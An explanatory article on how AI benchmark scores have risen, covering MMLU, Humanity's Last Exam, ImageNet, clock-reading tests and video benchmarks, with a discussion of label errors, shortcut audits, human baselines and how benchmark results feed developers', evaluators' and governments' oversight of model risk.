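# How fast AI benchmark scores rise, and what the pace means for overseeing model risk

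## What is a benchmark, and why do overseers of AI risk watch benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scores on many benchmarks have risen fast. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. These gains matter outside research because companies and governments rely partly on such tests when they make decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026),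 a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

### From one question to a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One of the easier sample questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100. The choices are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100, but someone who just subtracts 25 from 100 would choose A.

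To score a language model, a program gives it the question and the choices, then reads the probability the model assigns to each of the four letters. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer, and a near miss gets no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, how many chromosomes a human body cell contains. It picked 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, so it scored zero, although 23 is the number of chromosome pairs.

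A benchmark's test set is the set of questions that count towards the score. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, and its other 1,800 or so serve as worked examples and for tuning. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right, and the error rate is the share it doesn't. GPT-3 had an accuracy of 43.9%, so its error rate was 56.1%.

The 43.9% score overstates how much the model knows, because blind guessing among four choices gets 25% on average (the chance level). If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so an accuracy of 43.9% means *k* is about 25%. This estimate is rough, since a model can often rule out a choice or two without knowing the answer. The 43.9% is also an average, and scores varied widely by subject: GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, barely above chance.

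Short-answer questions mostly avoid the guessing problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses them for about three quarters of its 2,500 questions. To answer one of them, a model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. A second language model checks each reply against the answer key, so a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count. The benchmark includes only questions that several leading models had failed, which is partly why the first published scores were low: 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1. Some of the steep rise in a benchmark's scores therefore comes from its builders' decision to start with questions that models fail.

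### Compared with whom?

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the same test under stated conditions. It depends heavily on the group. On MMLU, workers without special training, whom Hendrycks and colleagues recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, got 34.5%. No group of experts sat the test, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%. They based this on the results of top candidates in the underlying exams, and made an educated guess where they had no results. In 2020, GPT-3 scored higher than the untrained workers but 46 points below the expert estimate.

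Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test models on images together with text. Only 49 have a human baseline, and only one of those baselines has a stated time limit for the people who took the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists what readers need to know about a baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Without these details, a headline about models overtaking humans is hard to interpret.

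It also helps to check whether a score is a percentage of the human baseline or of the problems solved. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The leading model in the same publication's February 2026 ranking, which compares models running with identical supporting software, solved about 76.8% of the problems.

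A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is not one today, because newer models are far more capable.

### What a percentage point is worth

Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% cuts the error rate from 50% to 40%, which removes a fifth of the errors. Raising it from 90% to 95% is half as large a gain in percentage points but removes half of the errors. In general, a rise from accuracy *a* to accuracy *b* removes a share (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the errors.

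*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) gives two more figures from Stanford's survey. One is for Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks at a computer's command line, and the other is for a set of cybersecurity problems. The last column of the table below gives the formula's result for each of the four rises.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
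|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 8% | 38.3% | 30 | about 33% |
| OSWorld | about 12% | 66.3% | 54 | about 62% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20% | 77.3% | 57 | about 72% |
| Cybersecurity problems | 15% | 93% | 78 | about 92% |

The cybersecurity score rose by about two and a half times as many points as the score on Humanity's Last Exam. The contrast in error rates is much larger. The failure rate on the cybersecurity problems fell twelvefold, from 85% to 7%, while models still fail on more than 60% of the exam questions.

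Errors matter most in jobs with many steps. If a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 60% of the time. Going from 50% to 60% per step is a larger gain in percentage points, but it raises the completion rate only from 0.1% to 0.6%, which nobody would notice in practice.

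Counting errors is less useful when scores are low. A rise from 1% to 4% removes only 3% of the errors but quadruples the successes, and if the task is dangerous, the first few successes may be what an overseer most wants to know about. Those successes may also be luck, and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

Luck affects scores less on larger tests. The standard error of a score measures how much it would vary from one random sample of questions to another. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% on a 100-question test, the standard error is 5 points, so a 3-point gap between two models is little evidence that one is better. At 90% on the whole of MMLU, it is a quarter of a point. Large tests can therefore distinguish models of similar ability, at least until saturation, when the best models all score too close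 to the top to be separated.

### Who oversees model risk

A risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards are enough. Developers make the first one because they have the model before anyone else. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of these plans contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. In late 2025, Meta's plan committed it not to release a model in its "high" risk tier and to stop developing one in its "critical" tier, and Anthropic's plan required stricter security and controls on use once a model could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

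Some developers wrote benchmark scores into these plans. xAI based its thresholds on scores from public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Magic, a smaller developer, set a threshold for benchmark scores. If a model passed it, the company would run fuller tests for dangerous capabilities and add protections, or halt development. Developers thus use their own assessments to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Doubt alone can lead them to add safeguards. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

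Outside evaluators include auditors, research groups and specialist testing firms. They may run benchmarks or do red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the model. Their findings mainly inform decisions about safeguards, since developers can fix the weaknesses that evaluators find, and a serious enough finding is a reason to delay a release. Governments can also use the findings as evidence that does not come from the company under review. But outside evaluators have limited access, because developers hold the training data and internal test results and keep much of this private. Bengio and colleagues found few outside checks on whether companies keep to their own plans, and no standard way to audit this.

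Governments review what developers and evaluators produce, and sometimes test models themselves. The European Union's AI Act places safety and transparency duties on makers of general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice sets out what the most advanced models call for, including evaluations, risk assessment and reports of serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety plans and incidents. Other governments use different policy tools, but according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, they increasingly agree that current tests often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. Where it has the legal power, a government can use a review to delay a release, demand more safeguards or order the withdrawal of a model already in use. Withdrawal works for a model that runs on its developer's own servers,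 but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

All of these overseers have better tools than benchmarks for judging a particular danger. In an uplift study, for example, people attempt a task with and without a model's help, and the difference shows what the model adds. But such studies need participants, experts and time. A benchmark is easy to rerun on every new model, and its results are comparable across companies and dates, so it is a natural first filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Phan and colleagues offered Humanity's Last Exam to policymakers as a common reference point for this sort of discussion.

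Benchmarks of general ability don't directly measure danger. Phan and colleagues barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so a high score on their exam is only indirect evidence of weapons risk. Developers run separate chemical and biological tests for that risk, but their reporting has been patchy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. Many of the recommended details appear inconsistently, and a few appear in none of the three reports.

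### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they intend and which safeguards are in place. For example, two models might both solve 93% of a set of cybersecurity problems. One runs on its developer's servers, where staff vet customers and monitor for attacks. The other is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. An overseer should treat the two very differently, despite their identical scores.

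Benchmark scores can be just as poor a guide to the risk of accidental harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

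A model's risk can also change even if the model itself doesn't. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that standard, the same model looks more dangerous if it is the first of its kind than if a comparable one is already free to download.

### A result has a date

Even a quick risk assessment starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, because it describes a model at one date and newer models keep arriving. If the 30-point rise on Humanity's Last Exam was spread evenly over the year, the best score rose 2.5 points a month, and a description of the frontier written in January was 15 points out of date by July. Bengio and colleagues point out that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

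A model's abilities can also change without new training. Users can give it more computing time per answer or connect it to other software. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model named s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rise substantially with more computing time. This weakens rules that select models for scrutiny by the computing power used to train them, because the extra ability comes during use. It also means that a system's abilities may differ a few months after testing, even if its parameters are the same.

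Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in ineffective rules, but waiting for firm evidence may let harm come first. A model's successes on tests ease this dilemma more than its failures do. If a model solves a dangerous problem without having seen the answer before, it can presumably do so again, so the result is lasting evidence. A failure shows only that the model did not solve the problem on that occasion, with the instructions, tools and computing time it was given. Decisions to release a model without extra safeguards usually rest on such failures, which are the first findings to go out of date.

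## How fast has image recognition improved?

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers used part of it for a yearly contest in image recognition. The format barely changed, so the results are an unusually clear record of how quickly models can approach the maximum score on a benchmark.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest's rules. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories such as "red fox" or "water bottle". The programs then labelled about 100,000 test photographs, whose correct labels the organisers kept secret.

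Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which a program's most confident guess differs from the label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of its five most confident guesses matches the label. The contest came to rank entries by top-5 error because each photograph has only one label but may show several objects. If a picture labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a program that correctly names the apple would be marked wrong on a single guess, but with five guesses it can name both. Guessing at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

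### Eight years of winners

Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning error rates up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the 2016 figure from ImageNet's results page, and the 2017 figure from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), which describes that year's winner. A chart by the organisers in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows the same figures, rounded.

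| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Share of the previous year's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (entered as SuperVision) | 16.42% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 25% |

The jump in 2012 came from a single team of three researchers at the University of Toronto. Their entry, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that learns from the training pictures which visual patterns matter. Earlier winners had relied on patterns that people designed by hand. The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so without AlexNet the best result would not have improved that year. By 2014 all the top teams used convolutional networks.

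If an error rate falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂ in *t* years, it halves every *t*/log₂(*e*₁/*e*₂) years on average. Over the whole contest, the error halved about every 23 months. It halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2015, then slowed to a rate of one halving every three years between 2015 and 2017.

The comparison is fair only from 2012 on, because before that the organisers replaced some of the 1,000 categories each year. With 100,000 test photographs, the standard error of a 2.5% error rate is about 0.05 percentage points, so even the small gain in 2017 was real. But the late winners were ensembles, which combine the answers of several networks. One of the 2017 team's networks, given a single crop of each photograph, had an error rate of 4.47% on a separate set of images, about twice that of the winning ensemble.

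In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues still described the contest's datasets as "far from saturated". In image classification, even the best entry did poorly on categories such as "velvet" and "restaurant". Three years later the winner missed about one photograph in 44, and the organisers held a workshop, ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), to mark the last competition.

### The human score came from one person

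The usual figure for human top-5 error on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one annotator. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures each, and two people used it to choose five labels per photograph. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. The second person practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Whether GoogLeNet did better than a human therefore depends on which annotator it is compared with.

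The human error of 5.1% on 1,500 images is about 76 mistakes, with a standard error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the human figure. The gap of 0.16 points is far too small to show that the program was better than even that one annotator. ResNet's 3.57%, at the end of the year, was clearly below the human figure, but it too came from an ensemble. According to *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, a single 152-layer ResNet given one crop of each photograph had an error between 5.5% and 6.7%, depending on crop size.

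The annotator and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. ImageNet's categories include more than 120 breeds of dog, and 37% of the annotator's mistakes were mix-ups between closely related things, such as similar animals. Another 24% happened because the annotator didn't think of the right category. GoogLeNet had much less trouble with either, but about a fifth of its mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the annotator's mistakes. GoogLeNet also had trouble with drawings, toys and photographs with colour filters.

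"Better than humans" in 2015 therefore meant making fewer mistakes than one trained person on a test where knowing dog breeds helped a lot. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result doesn't show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

### What the late gains were worth

Researchers had tuned their programs against the same ImageNet pictures for years, so some of the progress might have come from adapting to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and recruited workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels using the same instructions. Then they ran models from a decade of research on both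 sets.

Every model's top-1 accuracy was lower on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that did best on the old set fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the contest.

Recht and colleagues consider three possible causes of the drop. One is chance, but with 10,000 images chance explains about one point at most. Another is adaptation to the old test pictures. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, though, and the ranking hardly changed. Adaptation should have made the newest models lose the most, since they came after the most tuning. A model's accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 times its accuracy on the old set, minus 20.2 percentage points. By this formula, a model with 60% on the old set gets about 46% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets about 69%, so a 20-point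 lead grows to about 22 points.

That leaves the third cause, a difference in the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. A later analysis, mentioned in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), attributes the drop to a statistical bias accidentally introduced in the replication. On either account, the size of the drop is weak evidence of whether progress was real. The stable ranking is better evidence, and it suggests that the newer models really were better. But the exact accuracy depended on small choices about which photographs to include, so any claim that a model beat people by a point or two depended on those choices too.

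Beyer and colleagues revised the labels of the existing 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, a public set that researchers use for testing. A varied group of models proposed labels for each image. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the remaining images, about half, five people per task judged whether each proposed object was present. An image could now have several correct labels, and a model's top guess counted as right if it matched any of them. About 29% of the images that people relabelled showed several objects or fell under categories that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

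Recent gains were smaller when measured with the new labels. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. When some of the best models disagreed with the original labels, human judges sided with the model more often than not.

Part of the rise in ImageNet scores came from models learning which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling process tends to favour. For example, more than three quarters of the pictures of desktop computers also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label on about 30% of these pictures, but two of the best models matched it on 71%. VGG16, an older network, had already reached 60%, so this habit wasn't entirely new. On some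 other categories, such as "cucumber" and "swing", VGG16 did worse than picking a correct label at random, while the newer models did better.

These results seem to conflict. Recht and colleagues found that late gains carried over in full to new pictures, while Beyer and colleagues found that about half of them vanished under new labels. The likely explanation is that Recht and colleagues copied the original labelling process, so a model that had learned the quirks of that process would score higher on both test sets. Testing a model on new questions from the same source can show whether it has memorised the old test, but not whether it has learned quirks that both sets of questions share. Developers and evaluators who refresh a safety test by writing more questions in the same way face the same limit.

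For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to label the validation images again. They judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images need more than one label, and 3.8% contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only about 5 wrong labels in 1,500 test images. But they found these while inspecting the mistakes of one person and one program, so they would have missed wrong labels that both had matched.

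Some of the errors take careful investigation to find. One photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the team traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

With the corrected labels, accuracy rises by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet and by 5% to 6% for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. Part of the rise is automatic, because any of several labels now counts as correct, but the difference between the two groups fits Beyer and colleagues' finding that the old labels favour models that learned ImageNet's quirks. Volkov and colleagues note that top-1 accuracy remains the most widely reported figure in the field, and most researchers still calculate it with the 2012 labels.

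### From naming objects to answering questions

A program that can only choose from 1,000 labels can't count the people in a photograph or describe what a graph shows. As naming objects became routine, researchers moved to tests that combine a picture with a question. An early one, VQA (visual question answering), uses questions about everyday scenes. To answer them, a model has to interpret the question and find the relevant part of the picture.

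MMMU, a later benchmark, is much harder because it requires more than recognising objects. *Lost in Time* (2025) describes it as having about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, in subjects from art to engineering. A question might require a model to use figures from a table in a calculation, or to interpret a medical image.

MMMU scores rose quickly in 2025. In the scores that Stanford HAI reproduces, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, gets 81.3%, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in February 2026 with 88.2%. The error rate of Google's models therefore fell by 37% in about 11 months, which is about as much as the error rate of ImageNet's winners fell in an average year between 2012 and 2015.

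The human baseline on MMMU is 88.6%, the score of the best human expert. This is a far more demanding baseline than ImageNet's, which came from a single annotator, and the leading model was 0.4 points short of it. Even on all 11,500 questions, a score near 88% has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the gap is weak evidence that the best expert was still ahead. Two other Gemini models were within 0.7 points of the leader, so MMMU scores were no longer much use for telling which of the three was best.

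MMMU-Pro, the harder successor to MMMU, leaves out questions that models could answer without looking at the picture and raises the number of choices to as many as ten, which makes lucky guesses rarer. It was still in use in autumn 2026. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, lists MMMU-Pro among its current additional tests, while several well-known text benchmarks have moved to a "legacy" list. The firm's main index is mostly text-based and excludes MMMU-Pro, so a model's headline ranking there may be a poor guide to how well it interprets images.

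### Models that pass exams but can't read a clock

Most adults can read a clock with hands at a glance, but AI models often misread them. *Lost in Time* tested seven models on 62 pictures of such clocks, and according to Stanford HAI the best of them, Gemini 2.0, gave the exact time for only 22.6%, or 14 pictures. That is a small sample, but models also do poorly on ClockBench, a larger test with 180 clock designs and 720 questions. People read 90.1% of its valid clocks correctly, while the best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 50.6%.

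The same models could do very well on MMMU:

| Model | MMMU | ClockBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 8.9% |

When people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes. The models' typical error was between one and three hours. Errors this large suggest that the models often misinterpreted the clock altogether, for example by mistaking the hour hand for the minute hand, rather than just being imprecise about where a hand pointed.

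One possible cause is that training data may contain few clocks showing a wide range of times. Fu, González and colleagues (2025), in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, call this the probable reason, and they tried to fix it by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on clock pictures. According to Stanford HAI, 5,000 of the pictures were computer-generated. The model improved on familiar styles of clock but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When it confused the two hands, it also became worse at judging where they pointed. The extra training helped, but it didn't give the model a general method for reading a dial.

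A high average score on picture questions is poor evidence about any one visual skill. If a system's risk depends on whether it can read a pressure gauge, overseers have to test it on pressure gauges. Low scores can also rise quickly. OpenAI's models went from 15% on ClockBench with GPT-5.2 to 50.6% with GPT-5.4.

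## How fast has video understanding improved?

A video contains information that no single frame does. For example, one frame of a half-open door doesn't show whether someone is opening or closing it. To answer questions about a video, a model may have to work out the order of events, how an object moved or why a glass fell. In a long recording, it may also have to connect a remark in the first minute with a scene an hour later.

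Testing these skills costs more than testing models on photographs. Google's Gemini models process one frame per second by default (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*), so an hour of video amounts to 3,600 images. Many testers save money by showing a model only a few dozen evenly spaced frames. If a model gets 32 frames from an hour-long video, they are almost two minutes apart, and it can easily miss the event that the question is about. Good questions also take a lot of work to produce. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark with 3,200 questions, took 62 people more than 3,300 hours to build, or about an hour per question.

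### Naming the action

The first widely used video benchmarks only required a program to name the action in a short clip. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) introduced UCF101, about 13,000 clips of 101 actions, and their own program named 44.5% of them correctly. Carreira and Zisserman reached 98.0% in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017). Over those five years, the error rate halved about once a year, compared with once every 16 months during ImageNet's fastest period.

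Carreira and Zisserman got that result by first training their network on Kinetics-400, a much larger collection with 400 actions. Progress on Kinetics-400 was slower. The best accuracy was about 61% when the benchmark appeared in 2017, and *InternVideo2* (2024) reached about 92%, so the error halved roughly every three years. The same model got about 92% on Kinetics-600 and 86% on Kinetics-700, two later versions with more actions. These benchmarks have no widely used human baseline, so nobody can say when programs overtook people on them.

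A single video frame often reveals the action. If it shows a pool, the person is probably swimming. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) designed the Something-Something benchmark to remove such hints. Its 174 categories have names like "pushing something from left to right", where "something" can be any object. Playing such a clip backwards changes the correct answer, even though the frames are the same. Their first model scored 11.5%. By 2024, InternVideo2 had reached about 77% on a larger second edition.

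### Questions about longer videos

Once language models could process images, researchers began testing them with questions about videos. MVBench, a benchmark from late 2023, covers motion and the order of events in short clips. The top score in Stanford HAI's ranking of 15 models is 74.1%, up from 51.1% for VideoChat2, which was released with the benchmark. But none of the 15 models comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so 74.1% is a poor guide to what frontier models can do.

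Leading developers adopted Video-MME, a 2024 benchmark that uses videos of different lengths. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 75% without subtitles. AI Stats' *video mme*, which collects developers' own results, lists 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and 89.5% for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro in February 2026. *Video-MME v2*, by the Video-MME Team that made the benchmark, says that scores are gradually saturating but users still notice a clear gap between the scores and how well the models work.

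Video-MMMU, from January 2025, tests whether models can learn from educational videos, which average more than eight minutes. Some questions require only a detail from the video, while others require applying its lesson to a new problem. OpenAI reported 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro that November, both above the human baseline of 74.4%. Stanford HAI says that no model had reached the baseline as of 2025 and that the best score was 66%, but it relies on a leaderboard that leaves out the leading developers' newer models.

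A model may already know a video's subject, so these scores don't show how much it learned from watching. Video-MMMU therefore also compares performance on the application questions before and after the video. Human experts improved by 33.1 on this measure. The best model in Stanford HAI's chart, GPT-4o, improved by 15.6, and about a third of the models did worse after watching.

The usual test for hour-long videos is LVBench. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *LVBench* that progress on clips of under a minute wasn't enough for uses such as live sports commentary or film reviews. Wizwand's collection of results, *Long Video Understanding on LVBench Overall 2024*, lists 33.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 48.9% for GPT-4o. By August 2026, the best of the four models with scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) had 85.4%. The others had 84.2% (Google's previous version), 78.9%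 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) and 68.5% (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5), so LVBench was still useful for distinguishing some current models.

### Answering without watching

Some of these points come from questions that a model can answer without following the video. *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022) describes a model that trained on only one frame per video, so it could not learn about motion or order. It still answered questions about videos surprisingly well.

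Language models made the problem worse, because they can guess the answers to many questions from the text alone. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024), a video paper with the same title as the clock study, found that models given only the text of MVBench's questions did nearly as well as models that saw the videos. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gives examples of such questions. Anyone who knows about climbing can guess that a person descending a cliff relies on a rope for support. A model asked what a cat is doing can guess, from what cats typically do, that it is grooming itself.

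*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such shortcuts, audited 115 multiple-choice benchmarks. It used up to 300 questions from each and set a reference score with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which usually saw 32 frames per video. It then tested models with less information, starting with only the answer choices. A benchmark "broke" at the first step where a model came within five percentage points of the reference score.

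| What the models received | Benchmarks that broke at this step |
|---|---|
| Only the answer choices | 17 |
| The question and the choices | 13 |
| Answers to other questions in the benchmark | 5 |
| One frame, or written descriptions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Never broke | 38 |

Of the benchmarks tested, 35 broke before any model saw a frame. On one benchmark, a model given only the question and choices scored 71 points above chance. But not all 35 are easy to answer without the video. On some of those that broke at the first step, when the model saw only the choices, the reference model did little better than guessing even with the video, so a score near chance was enough to match it.

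Among the 78 benchmarks that had survived the earlier steps, a single frame was enough to come within five points of the reference score on only 8, while written descriptions were enough on 23. Those 23 have a milder weakness than benchmarks that can be guessed from the question, since the descriptions did contain information from the video, but the result shows that they mostly test what is visible in still images.

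On the 51 benchmarks where Song and colleagues ran both tests in the last step, models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled, and 78% when they saw only a tenth of the video. The most obvious explanation for the shuffling result is that few questions depend on the order of events, but part of it may reflect the models' inability to use order, since a model that can't use order would also lose little accuracy.

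Newer benchmarks did no better. Models could beat 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 without seeing any video frames, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. With only 26 benchmarks in the older group, chance could explain much of this difference. Song and colleagues suggest that the cause is the growing use of language models to write questions, which can make it possible to work out the answer from the text alone.

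Many benchmarks also contain fewer distinct questions than their size suggests. In 63 of the 115, at least half of the questions are near-duplicates. By one measure of variety, a typical sample of 200 questions contains only about 32 distinct ones. If such a sample were only as informative as 32 independent questions, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 9 points instead of 3.5, and many published gaps between models could be due to chance.

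### Tests that require watching

To block these shortcuts, Video-MME's successor excludes candidate questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone. Each question has eight choices of similar length, at least one of which fits part of the video but contradicts an important detail. More than 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, so they are less likely to be in models' training data.

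Seed 2.0 Pro answered 60.5% of the new questions correctly, compared with 89.5% on the old benchmark, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fell from 87.4% to 54.4%. Having eight answer choices instead of four explains little of the drop, since Seed 2.0 Pro still falls from about 86% to 55% after a correction for guessing. Kimi K2.5's score may have fallen partly because the testers gave it only 64 frames per video. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the models on the new questions, at 66.1%, and human experts scored 94.9%.

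The headline scores in *Video-MME-v2* are lower still, at 49.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 90.7 for the experts, because the benchmark grades answers in groups of four questions about the same video. In some groups, a model with *N* correct answers gets (*N*/4)² of the credit, so two out of four gets a quarter. In the others, the questions are steps in a chain of reasoning, and correct answers after the first mistake don't count. *Video-MME-v2* concludes from the lower scores that even the best models are inconsistent across related questions.

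The scores don't really support this, because the squared score is almost entirely a restatement of accuracy. Suppose a model answers a share *p* of questions correctly and its mistakes fall at random across the groups. Its expected score under the squared rule is then *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4. This formula predicts 49% for Gemini 3 Pro (*p* = 0.661), which scored 50.8, and 91% for the human experts, who scored 91.7. The plain 29-point gap in accuracy is therefore a better measure of how far Gemini 3 Pro was behind the experts.

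Six months later, Song and colleagues published Video-Index, a test of 840 questions from existing benchmarks, chosen because they best resisted the shortcuts in the audit. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 79.3%, and human volunteers scored 55.0%. Models had improved in the meantime, but the human baselines also differ. The experts on Video-MME-v2 came from the team that had reviewed and helped revise its questions, which gave them an advantage over the volunteers.

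GPT-6 Astra also had tools for searching a video and zooming in. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered the same questions with and without such tools, its accuracy was 19.8 points higher with them. But its two scores in the published table differ by only 13.8 points, so the scores in the table don't all seem to cover the same questions. This mismatch is probably too small to explain GPT-6 Astra's lead over the volunteers, but the exact size of that lead is uncertain.

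Tools also let models process long videos more efficiently. Doshi and Lučić report that letting a Gemini model choose which parts to watch, and at what speed, reduces the amount of data it processes by up to 88% and raises accuracy by up to 7%. An assessment that gives a model a fixed set of frames may therefore underestimate what users can do with the model.

### How the pace compares with ImageNet's

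Models passed the human baseline on Video-MMMU within seven months of its launch, whereas on ImageNet they took about five years from the first contest to beat the human error rate. But models started much closer to human performance on Video-MMMU. The best early score was 65.8%, so matching people meant removing only a quarter of the errors, compared with about four fifths on ImageNet.

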